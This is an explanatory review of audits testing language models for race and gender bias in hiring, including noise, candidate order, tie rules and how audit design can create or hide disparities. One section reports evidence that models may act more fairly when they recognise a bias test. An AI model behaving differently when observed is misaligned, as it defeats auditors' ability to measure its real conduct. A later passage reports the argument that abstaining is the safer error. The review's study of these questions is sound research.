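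In the *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, Gaebler and colleagues converted the ratings into hiring rates. The differences between groups were a few percentage points and were largest at the strictest cutoffs. The bias would therefore be larger for an employer who interviews only the top-rated candidates than for one who screens out only the weakest. For a single applicant, random variation matters more than the average bias. In early trials, the same application's rating varied by around half a point on the five-point scale between runs, while the researchers designed the experiment to detect average differences of a tenth of a point.

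GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minority candidates when the researchers changed the test. They reworded the prompt four times, dropped the written summary, left out the interview, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Names made little difference once the analysis accounted for the group they signalled, so a few individual names are unlikely to explain the result.

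Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that the researchers caution against treating the result as a "fairness fix". It suggests that the result may reflect overcorrection during post-training. Gaebler and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, since they tested no pre-trained models. They also warn that the direction of the effect may differ in other hiring tasks, so it is risky for an employer to assume that a model that favoured women in one audit will do so elsewhere.

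### Is this a reversal between generations?

GPT-3.5 illustrates that risk. It favoured women and minority candidates in the teaching applications, by about the average margin for the eight models, but favoured men and White-coded names under Gao and colleagues' prompt. Earlier audits by An and colleagues and by the *JobFair* team also found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher, so its clear preference for men in Gao and colleagues' audit is unusual.

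Part of the disagreement may come from the model version, since OpenAI sold several models under the name GPT-3.5-turbo. Gaebler and colleagues used the January 2024 release, while Gao and colleagues list theirs as a May 2023 release. The tasks were also very different. Gaebler and colleagues had the model read a full application for a teaching job and write about it before giving a rating. Gao and colleagues gave it a short structured profile for an entry-level job, often in an office, and had it answer with one word.

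Gao and colleagues claim that the bias reversed, which would mean that models from 2023 generally favoured White and male candidates, but they tested only one model from that year, GPT-3.5-turbo. Gaebler and colleagues tested Claude Instant, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, and found no general preference for men or White candidates among their models. Together with Anthropic's 2023 tests of Claude 2, these results suggest that the tilt towards women and minority candidates existed before 2024, at least in other tasks. Running the yes-or-no test on several more models from 2023 would show whether GPT-3.5-turbo was typical of its generation.

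A second argument for a common change across generations also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated, which they interpret as a sign that one mechanism in post-training moved both. The correlation is about 0.31 across all thirteen models with both results, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the later models, how strongly a model favoured Black-coded names was almost unrelated to how strongly it favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gender gap and no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap and a modest gender gap.

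Several features of the test limit how far its results apply to real screening.

- The prompt gave the employer, job title, location and posting date but no list of requirements, so the models had little to compare the qualifications with.
- A name was the only signal of race or gender. Real resumes can also reveal them through colleges, memberships and pronouns.
- The researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's newer models can do before answering. An employer might leave it on, and the audit does not show whether the gaps would then be the same.
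- The audit included no pre-trained models, so it cannot show whether post-training caused the change.

GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and pool of postings. Other models' rates differed by less than ten points between the two tests. Something other than the names evidently affected GPT-oss-120b's answers, so its small gaps deserve less confidence.

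In the audit, thirteen models from eight developers showed no significant preference for White-coded names under one simple prompt, and many showed the opposite preference. This does not establish that bias reversed between older and newer models. A preference for women is less general, since most models in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's audit favoured men.

### Is the tilt shrinking?

Gao and colleagues suggest that models first shifted towards favouring minority candidates and then moved towards neutrality as training methods matured. OpenAI's models fit this description. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-coded names, GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black-coded names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no gap. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names.

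Averaging the later models by year gives mixed results. The figures below use the published gaps but count Claude Haiku 4.5 under 2025, when Anthropic released it, rather than October 2024, the date Gao and colleagues give.

| Release year | Models | Average lead of Black-coded names | Average lead of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 1.03 points | 2.26 points |
| 2025 | 5 (4 for gender) | 0.53 points | 0.81 points |
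| 2026 | 4 | 0.86 points | 0.34 points |

Women's lead shrank each year, even when Claude 3 Haiku, which has a very large gap, is excluded. The lead of Black-coded names shows no such decline. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for most of the 2024 average, and without it the race gap would have grown every year, from 0.37 to 0.53 to 0.86 points. Both trends are uncertain because each year includes only four or five models, from a different mix of developers.

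Evidence on even newer models is limited but suggests that the gaps are small. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, two OpenAI models from a later generation than GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers took 572 CVs from eleven occupations and added one line to the top of each, either a name or a statement such as "Gender: Female". The models judged each CV on seven criteria, including skills, experience and education, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly with gender, ethnicity or region of origin.

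The estimates were close to zero. GPT-6 Luna scored women 0.33 points higher than men when the CV stated gender and 0.23 points higher when only the name signalled it. The differences for GPT-6.1 Sol were 0.02 and 0.26 points, respectively. Black candidates scored between 0.08 points lower and 0.30 points higher than White candidates, depending on the model and how the CV signalled race.

Ul Haq and colleagues warn that these results do not prove the absence of bias, because the models' scores varied so much when nothing in the CV had changed. Over seven runs on identical CVs, GPT-6 Luna's scores had a typical standard deviation of 4.11 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, and averaging over 572 CVs reduces it to

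$$\frac{4.11 \times \sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{572}} \approx 0.24$$

An average gap would therefore have to reach roughly half a point to stand out from this variation. An and colleagues needed about 361,000 resumes to measure gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 points in GPT-3.5, so a test with 572 CVs could easily miss the same bias in GPT-6 Luna.

Variation between runs itself matters to applicants. A candidate on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlist was left off in about 30% of runs, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing the demographic line altered the shortlists about as much as rerunning the model with the line unchanged.

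The same study also tested JEV, a decision model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Its scores barely change between runs, which makes small differences easier to detect. JEV scored women 0.12 to 0.16 points higher than men and Black candidates 0.20 to 0.24 points higher than White ones. These differences were tiny but statistically significant. They are in the same direction as those for most of the models in Gao and colleagues' audit, although JEV is a different kind of system.

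Two other recent audits also found little evidence of bias. Roy and colleagues tested four models with names that signalled race and ethnicity, and with Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes, and detected little or no bias in any of them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction.

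### Where larger gaps remain

The tilt is easier to see when a model has to choose between two people. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. Each model received a vacancy and two profiles and had to pick one candidate to interview. The study varied one candidate's name and graduation date, and ran each comparison ten times with that candidate first and ten times with the other first, to cancel out any position effect. It covered 76 occupations, with 121,600 choices per model.

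Most models preferred Black, female and younger candidates, but the size of the preference varied widely. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 chose women 9.8 percentage points more often than men, a larger gender gap than any in Gao and colleagues' audit. IBM's Granite 4 favoured Black candidates over White candidates by only 1.0 point, and Google's Gemma 3 favoured White candidates by 0.2 points. These models had no option to rate candidates as equal, so the gaps are not directly comparable with those from yes-or-no answers.

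Qualifications mattered far more than demographics. Bone and colleagues measured how well each candidate's skills, job titles and degree matched the vacancy. In the post-trained models, these measures explained 16.5% of the variation in callback rates on average, while race, gender and age together explained 1.6%. The rest came from unmeasured factors, including other differences between the two profiles.

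Rozado (2026) also found a preference for female candidates in pairwise comparisons of CVs, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates after adding realistic details about the employer. These larger gaps make it hard to conclude that the bias has disappeared from newer models. The audits with the smallest gaps mostly scored candidates one at a time, so their results may be due to that format as well as to the models being newer.

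The wording of the job advertisement can also reverse the pattern. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports tests of six models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Assertive, "agentic" wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and communal wording, which stresses cooperation and care, partly undid the penalty. The effect was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation between the groups of scores. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered non-White candidates' scores much more, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76. The candidates carried explicit demographic labels, which a follow-up experiment identified as the main cause of the differences, so names alone might produce weaker effects.

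A model can also favour women in one decision and men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 resumes. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. When acting as an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated an average of $899 more for the men, although it advanced women more often than men in Gao and colleagues' audit.

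Part of this salary gap came from the resumes' wording. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often write about men and women. Keita and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with 300 resumes and four models, in which both versions had the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior hiring expert. An employer who used GPT-4o-mini both to choose interviewees and to suggest pay could favour women at the first step and men at the second.

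## How much of a measured disparity comes from the audit itself?

An audit's design can create, exaggerate or hide a disparity between groups. The risk is greatest when a model compares candidates side by side. It may select whoever comes first or last in the prompt more often, and if the auditor bans ties, it must choose between candidates it would otherwise rate equally. Showing the model one application at a time avoids both problems. Gao and colleagues did this, so neither problem can explain the gaps of one to three percentage points they found in several models. Such audits can still miss a bias, either because the model behaves differently when it detects a test or because too few applications are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision.

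### The order of the candidates

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for each of 700 job descriptions across 70 professions. Rozado then showed each model the same CVs with the names swapped, so that a stronger CV could not favour either sex. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and all 22 significantly favoured women. They also chose the first-listed candidate in 63.5% of cases, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking preferred the second.

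Each sex came first equally often, so the position effect could not have produced the gender gap. But the same figures show what a careless design would have found. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons that the first candidate wins when the woman comes first, and $b$ the share when the man comes first. Then

$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 0.635 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{a+(1-b)}{2} = 0.569$$

which gives $a = 0.704$ and $b = 0.566$. An auditor who always listed the man first would have seen men win 56.6% of the comparisons and concluded that these models favour men. An auditor who always listed the woman first would have seen women win 70.4%, a lead about three times as large as the real one.

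Labels can have a similar effect. Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B". The models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, which looks like a slight preference for men. When Rozado alternated the labels between the sexes, the gender difference disappeared.

The direction of the order effect varies, so an auditor cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard bonus for coming first. The four models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the later resume. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger of two resumes 58% more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger resume came first, both models picked the weaker one more often. With four candidates, shown in all 24 possible orders, the strongest did best in last place.

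Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, also found that candidate order can lead a model to choose a strictly worse candidate, and that position effects are typically stronger than gender effects. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had earlier reported strong order effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Order effects also occur outside hiring. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models had to choose between two written summaries. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

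Showing every pair in both orders keeps position bias from looking like discrimination, but position bias can still make discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose a model compares a man and a woman many times, automatically picks whoever comes first in half of the comparisons, and chooses the woman 60% of the time in the rest. Over both orders, women win 55% of the comparisons, which understates the effect of sex when the model does weigh the candidates.

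### When the auditor bans ties

In the preprint *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado also had the models score each CV on its own from 1 to 10. The averages were 8.61 for men and 8.65 for women, and no single model showed a significant difference. Women's lead of almost 14 percentage points in the other format nearly disappeared when the models scored the same CVs individually.

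Rozado explains the result as a bias that appears when models compare candidates but stays hidden when they score them separately. The models may also have found no real difference between the CVs and used the candidate's sex to break the tie because they had to name a winner. Both explanations could be true, but they predict different results for an employer whose system allows ties.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much the audit itself contributes to a measured disparity by changing the rule about ties between resumes. They wrote 20 resumes for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section of additional information. One version was a neutral control, and the others suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through community work, activities and interests. Nine models compared versions with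 this section to the same resume without it, with each pair shown in both orders. Depending on the experiment, the instructions banned, allowed or encouraged ties.

When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. When they banned ties, the models overwhelmingly chose the first candidate. The models also preferred a resume with an extra section to one without it. Neutral sections won 64.8% of these comparisons, and sections that signalled a background won 58.8% to 63.4%. The Anglo section also did worse than the neutral one, so this difference is not simply a penalty for minorities.

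Forced choices against the Anglo version gave an impact ratio of 0.39, less than half the 0.8 threshold. If every comparison had exactly one winner, one side won about 28% of the time and the other 72%. The disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious and attribute it to position and format, but that explanation may be too simple. If they balanced the order here as they did in their main comparisons, position should have cancelled out, and something in the text must also have broken the ties. The ratio is badly misleading as a measure of how the models rate the candidates, but it could be accurate as a prediction for a hiring tool that must rank near-identical candidates without ties.

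Real applicants are rarely identical. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) let models give candidates the same rank. The models gave tied ranks in every set of identical applications, but in none of the sets whose applications differed in quality. A preference that only breaks ties would therefore matter mainly among closely matched finalists.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, compared answer formats on the same ten models. When forced to choose between equal candidates, the models favoured women by 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, choosing the woman about 68% of the time. Yes-or-no decisions about people with male or female names averaged 0.00. When the models wrote descriptions of workers, the results leaned towards male stereotypes. The forced-choice preference was even stronger for social class, where the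 models picked the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions.

### Can the model read the signal?

An audit will find no bias if the model does not detect the signal of group membership, even if the model would be biased given a clearer signal. Chen and Xiao checked whether the models detected the signal by asking them to infer each candidate's background from a single resume. Every version of the resume listed English as the only language, so the models had to rely on the additional section.

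The models named the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was right every time when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest, while random guessing among the five groups would be right 20% of the time. An audit that used only faint cues could make the weakest model look fair because it had failed to detect them.

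Detecting the demographic signal did not visibly change the models' scores. When the models scored resumes separately, Chen and Xiao could rule out any common difference larger than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo versions. Their yes-or-no test was less informative because most models shortlisted every candidate, so those models could not show a gap.

Keita and colleagues found that signals of race can also differ in strength between groups. In a check on 504 resume versions, four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. An audit that compares White and Black candidates may therefore be measuring how models treat Black candidates relative to candidates of unknown race.

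### Tests that a model recognises

Two resumes that differ only in the name look very much like a discrimination test. If a model treats candidates more equally when it detects such a test, an audit that uses these pairs will understate the model's bias in ordinary use.

Lukk (2026) studied this in *FairFund-Bench* using requests for charitable aid. Fourteen models rated the requests one at a time, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among the claimants. In transparent tests, the requests in a prompt differed only in the claimants' names. In disguised tests, the claimants also had different circumstances, which Lukk rotated among the groups so that no group had a stronger case overall.

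In the transparent tests, the typical model divided the money equally every time. In the disguised tests, it did so in 2% of cases where race varied and 28% where gender varied. The average gap between White claimants and other groups grew from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women grew from $25 to $102. Some of this growth could be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so random differences could not cancel out across models, and those differences could grow once the models stopped dividing the money equally.

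The direction of bias also depended on the task. When rating requests separately, the models gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants on a five-point scale, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian claimants. When ranking requests together, the models placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White claimants and showed no clear difference for Black claimants. Lukk suggests that such differences in format explain why earlier audits disagreed.

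Lukk offers several explanations for the equal division. The models may have recognised the test, or they may have learned to divide the money equally from similar tests in their training text. Equal division may also be the right answer to identical requests. Lukk notes that the models divided the money unequally when the requests gave different reasons for needing help. But a person's reason for needing help, unlike their name, is relevant to the decision.

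Vohra and Ravikiran used a better comparison, with applications that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these too, so ties are not specific to race or gender. The models may still have given ties because they recognised a test. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, whether the applications differed by race or by hobby. Both kinds of comparison combined otherwise identical text with apparent test recognition, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

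Test recognition is also hard to measure. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose that answer for 70% of the disguised race tests and 74% of placebo tests, in which all the names came from the same group. The list had suggested the answer, since the figures were 2% and 5% when the models had to describe the purpose in their own words. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that reveals test recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

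Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests noticeably more or less often when they appeared to be observed. But telling a model that it is being tested can have a strong effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment, unrelated to hiring, in which bias fell in almost all of the models when every prompt included a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation. That sentence may have worked partly as an instruction to behave well, so the result does not show how much a model's own suspicion would matter.

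### Unequal subsamples

A paired audit assumes that both groups submit the same applications. This assumption can fail when researchers test only a subset of the material, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own study.

Researchers repeated part of their hiring test with two new versions of the prompt to see whether rewording the instructions would change how models rated Black and White applicants. With the first version, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names averaged 3.43. The new wording appeared to have created a large penalty for Black applicants.

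The cause was the schedule that assigned names to applications, which repeated in a pattern that gave some applications more Black names and others more White names. Under the original instructions, applications with Black names in this subset already averaged 2.96 and those with White names 3.39, so the gap was 0.43 points before the rewording and 0.42 after it. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the wording's effect was close to zero. A new schedule that gave every application the same number of names from each group confirmed this.

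An error of this kind could equally hide discrimination, by giving stronger applications to the group that the model penalises.

### What 36 null results can rule out

Vohra and Ravikiran mainly wanted to find out whether Lukk's reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they presented each of 12 invented profiles under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in sets of four.

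The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering four groups, three fields and three formats. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), a difference that was significant only before the correction. The callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, and its interval excluded a gap of more than half a percentage point in either direction.

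The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 ranks. This was 0.094 standard deviations of rank, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. But the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the study does not establish that position mattered more than group membership.

A null result is informative only if the audit could have detected a bias. One way to check is to plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether the analysis recovers it, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their triage rankings.

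| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the smaller ones from zero, and most of the real effects in dispute are of the smaller size. The check is also more informative about triage than about hiring.

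Equivalence bounds give stronger evidence. An ordinary test asks whether the data are compatible with no effect. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out an effect larger than a margin that the researchers choose beforehand. The result counts as equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. For the hiring ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.090 points, the advantage for Black claimants that Lukk had found. The upper end of their interval is

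$$0.047 + 1.645 \times 0.023 \approx 0.085$$

or 0.084 before rounding the inputs. This is just inside the margin, so an advantage as large as Lukk's is unlikely in hiring. For the rankings, they could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black applicants, compared with a margin of 0.067. They reached that precision only by adding 12,000 ranked applications after seeing the first results, which they disclose. In lending and triage, the ranking data were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the published size.

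The margin of an equivalence test matters as much as the test itself. Ratings in the hiring experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.32 points, so the bound of 0.084 points is about 0.064 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is near the middle, a shift of that size changes the pass rate by roughly 2.5 percentage points. Large US employers favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, so a bias as large as theirs could fit within the margin.

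The yes-or-no result looks much more precise, but it comes from only 12 hiring profiles. The researchers compared 600 decisions about Black applicants with 600 about White ones. If those decisions had been independent, the callback gap would have had a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, but the reported standard error is 0.17. The names must have changed very few decisions, probably because most of the profiles were clearly above or below each model's standard for a callback. A larger set of profiles with more borderline applicants might have shown a gap.

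The null result has other limits. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether the models associated the names with the intended groups. They allowed ties in every ranking, so they did not test the forced choices in which other researchers found the largest preferences. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. In a small follow-up with two models, reasoning reduced Black applicants' rating advantage from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

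### Audits that share a model

Gao and colleagues' audit and Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test produced almost the same estimate for Qwen3.5-397B, although one study reports a significant bias and the other does not. Gao and colleagues found a callback gap of 1.04 percentage points in favour of Black-coded names, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.32. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, the model rated Black applicants 0.03 standard deviations higher, with an interval from about zero to 0.06. By the same rough conversion, that is about 1.2 percentage points.

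Gao and colleagues could detect the gap because they used far more varied material, including about 6,000 job postings. Qwen3.5-397B advanced only one member of the pair in 1,335 cases, or 5.6%. The model saw one candidate at a time, so there was no position effect and no need for a tie. Both members of a pair had the same profile, so unequal subsamples can't explain the gap either. If the models recognised the test and became more careful, the real gaps would be larger. The flaws described here therefore give little reason to dismiss the gaps of one to three points, although the choice of names or the sparse profiles could still have influenced them.

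GPT-OSS-120B can also be compared across two audits. Gao and colleagues found no significant race gap, and neither did Roy and colleagues, who tested it with 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or South Asian people.

Roy and colleagues found little or no bias overall, and this holds for three of their four models. For the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, 29 comparisons between groups were significant. It gave one resume for an orthopaedic surgeon a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

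None of the four models showed a significant difference in scores between Indian surnames associated with the constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes and other surnames. Some individual scores did differ greatly, as when DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" 30 points and "Rahul Tiwari" 70 for the same weakened resume. But Roy and colleagues selected such pairs after seeing the results, and they found others in which the candidate from the protected group scored higher. A few pairs in a large set of noisy scores will differ sharply by chance.

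Roy and colleagues' comparison of six answer formats shows how often the coarser ones miss a difference. The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model judged a resume more harshly after the researchers removed three required qualifications from it.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
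| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Nemotron-3-Ultra's yes-or-no answers changed for only two jobs, even though the candidates now lacked three requirements. A name is likely to have a much smaller effect, so a yes-or-no audit of this model would probably have missed the differences that appeared in its scores. With the rubric format, which checks each qualification separately, the models reliably detected added qualifications, but the share of missing ones they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

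### Checks that a sound audit needs

An auditor should first copy the format of the employer's system. A forced choice will exaggerate the disparity if that system scores applicants separately, and separate scores may conceal the disparity if it ranks applicants without ties. When the model compares candidates, the auditor should present each set in different orders, rotate any labels among the groups, and report how often the model declares a tie when ties are allowed.

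The applications need to include many borderline cases, since a name can change the outcome in these. Before comparing groups, the auditor should confirm that each group received the same applications, both overall and within every subset. The auditor can test whether the model associates the names with the intended groups, preferably in a separate session, because asking during the main test could alert the model.

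Two controls show what the audit can detect. In a placebo test, the researcher takes names from a single group and divides them into two arbitrary sets, so any gap between the sets is noise. In a planted-disparity test, the researcher adds a bias of known size and checks that the analysis finds it. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used both ideas in a study of stereotypes in eight languages, measuring how much scores moved when the test questions were merely reworded and checking that the analysis caught deliberately added shifts. The planted disparity should be the size of the smallest bias that would matter to applicants. An auditor who wants to report that a model is fair should also set an equivalence margin in advance, preferably in percentage points of the pass rate.

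Audits need to count refusals separately. In Guey and colleagues' audit, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every forced choice between a man and a woman, on the grounds that names alone were not enough to decide. Counting these refusals as neutral would treat them as fair decisions when the model made no decision, and excluding them would hide what may be the most appropriate response.

A single audit is also a poor basis for choosing the least biased product. Guey and colleagues compared how eight bias tests ranked nine models. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, their agreement was 0.07, no better than chance. An employer comparing two products should run both on the same applications, in the format it plans to use.

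## Does the preference outweigh better qualifications?

Most paired-resume audits can't show whether the preference outweighs better qualifications, because they compare equally qualified candidates. A model that picks the woman from two identical applications may have a preference that only breaks ties, or one strong enough to rank a less qualified woman above a more qualified man. A preference that strong would make employers miss out on better workers. The few studies that vary both qualifications and demographics suggest that qualifications usually outweigh demographics. There is the least evidence for resumes that state race or sex explicitly, which is where the preference between equally qualified candidates is largest.

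### Resumes with a known order of merit

To test whether a preference outweighs merit, an auditor needs pairs in which one candidate is clearly better. Recruiters' ratings and past hiring decisions are a poor way to determine which one is better, since they may be biased too. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Jane Castleman and colleagues at Princeton University instead created resumes whose order of merit was known in advance. They collected 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology and sales jobs, and had a language model list each job's required and preferred qualifications. The model then wrote a base resume that met every requirement but had none of the preferred qualifications. Removing one to three required qualifications made the candidate weaker, and adding one to three preferred ones made the candidate stronger.

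In each unequal pair, the stronger candidate has everything the weaker one has and something extra, so nobody has to decide whether, for example, a master's degree is worth more than three years of experience. For equal pairs, the researchers reworded a resume without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions different demographic signals.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of resumes, because a model may favour its own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), candidates who wrote their resumes with the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than candidates with human-written resumes. Castleman and colleagues found no consistent advantage of this kind in their data.

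Nine models then compared the resumes two at a time. The prompt told them to answer "first", "second" or, if the candidates were equally qualified, "ABSTAIN". Castleman and colleagues scored the answers on two measures. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the stronger candidate:

$$\text{criterion validity} = \frac{\text{unequal pairs in which the model picks the stronger candidate}}{\text{all unequal pairs}}$$

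Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which the model declines to choose:

$$\text{discriminant validity} = \frac{\text{equal pairs in which the model abstains}}{\text{all equal pairs}}$$

A model that chose at random between the candidates in every pair would score about 0.5 on criterion validity and 0 on discriminant validity, while a model that always abstained would score 0 and 1, respectively.

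### How often models pick the stronger candidate

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average criterion validity of 0.96. The table gives each model's score by the number of qualifications that separated the candidates, averaged over the two sets of resumes. The last column combines the overall error rate with the share of errors in which the model chose the weaker candidate.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Pairs in which it chose the weaker candidate |
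|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.990 | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.865 | 0.955 | 0.985 | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.850 | 0.950 | 0.980 | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.785 | 0.930 | 0.970 | about 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.975 | about 1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.695 | 0.885 | 0.930 | about 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.755 | 0.770 | about 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.915 | about 2% |
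| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.470 | 0.715 | 0.820 | about 2% |

Four models scored below 0.7 when a single qualification separated the candidates. Such small gaps are probably common for competitive jobs, where many applicants have similar records. But for the median model, 93% of errors were failures to choose either candidate, and only 7% were choices of the weaker one. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

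Castleman and colleagues argue that abstention is the safer error, because a person can review the pair and no qualified candidate loses out immediately. Whether it is safer depends on how the employer handles the abstentions. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B picked the stronger one 47% of the time and abstained in about half of the pairs. If the employer chose at random whenever the model abstained, the stronger candidate would be selected only about 72% of the time.

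It is also less certain than the method implies which candidate in a pair is better qualified. One job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". The supposedly stronger resume listed a computer science degree from Harvard, and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counted as an error, although the work history of the candidate with no listed education could arguably have met the requirement. In another pair, the resumes differed only by a sentence in the summary about technical curiosity and passion, and six of nine models abstained.

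Roy and colleagues built their 210 resumes the same way and had experts in each field check the intended order. The experts compared pairs that differed by one qualification, with the edited text highlighted, and agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgments. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what matters for a job. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than the experts on such pairs, at 0.90, but on different resumes.

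The scores were somewhat lower outside the original setting. Criterion validity dropped by 0.06 on average for nurse practitioners and by 0.09 for real resumes from software engineers, which Castleman and colleagues took from a Reddit forum and edited. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

### Abstaining between equals

Most models scored below 0.9 on discriminant validity, which means that they picked one of the equally qualified candidates instead of abstaining more than 10% of the time. They abstained less often when an award or a professional association signalled a candidate's demographic group than when only a name did.

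Neither measure means much alone. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B abstained in 96% of equal pairs, but it also abstained in 26% of unequal pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of equal pairs and only 6% of unequal ones, so it distinguished between the two more reliably.

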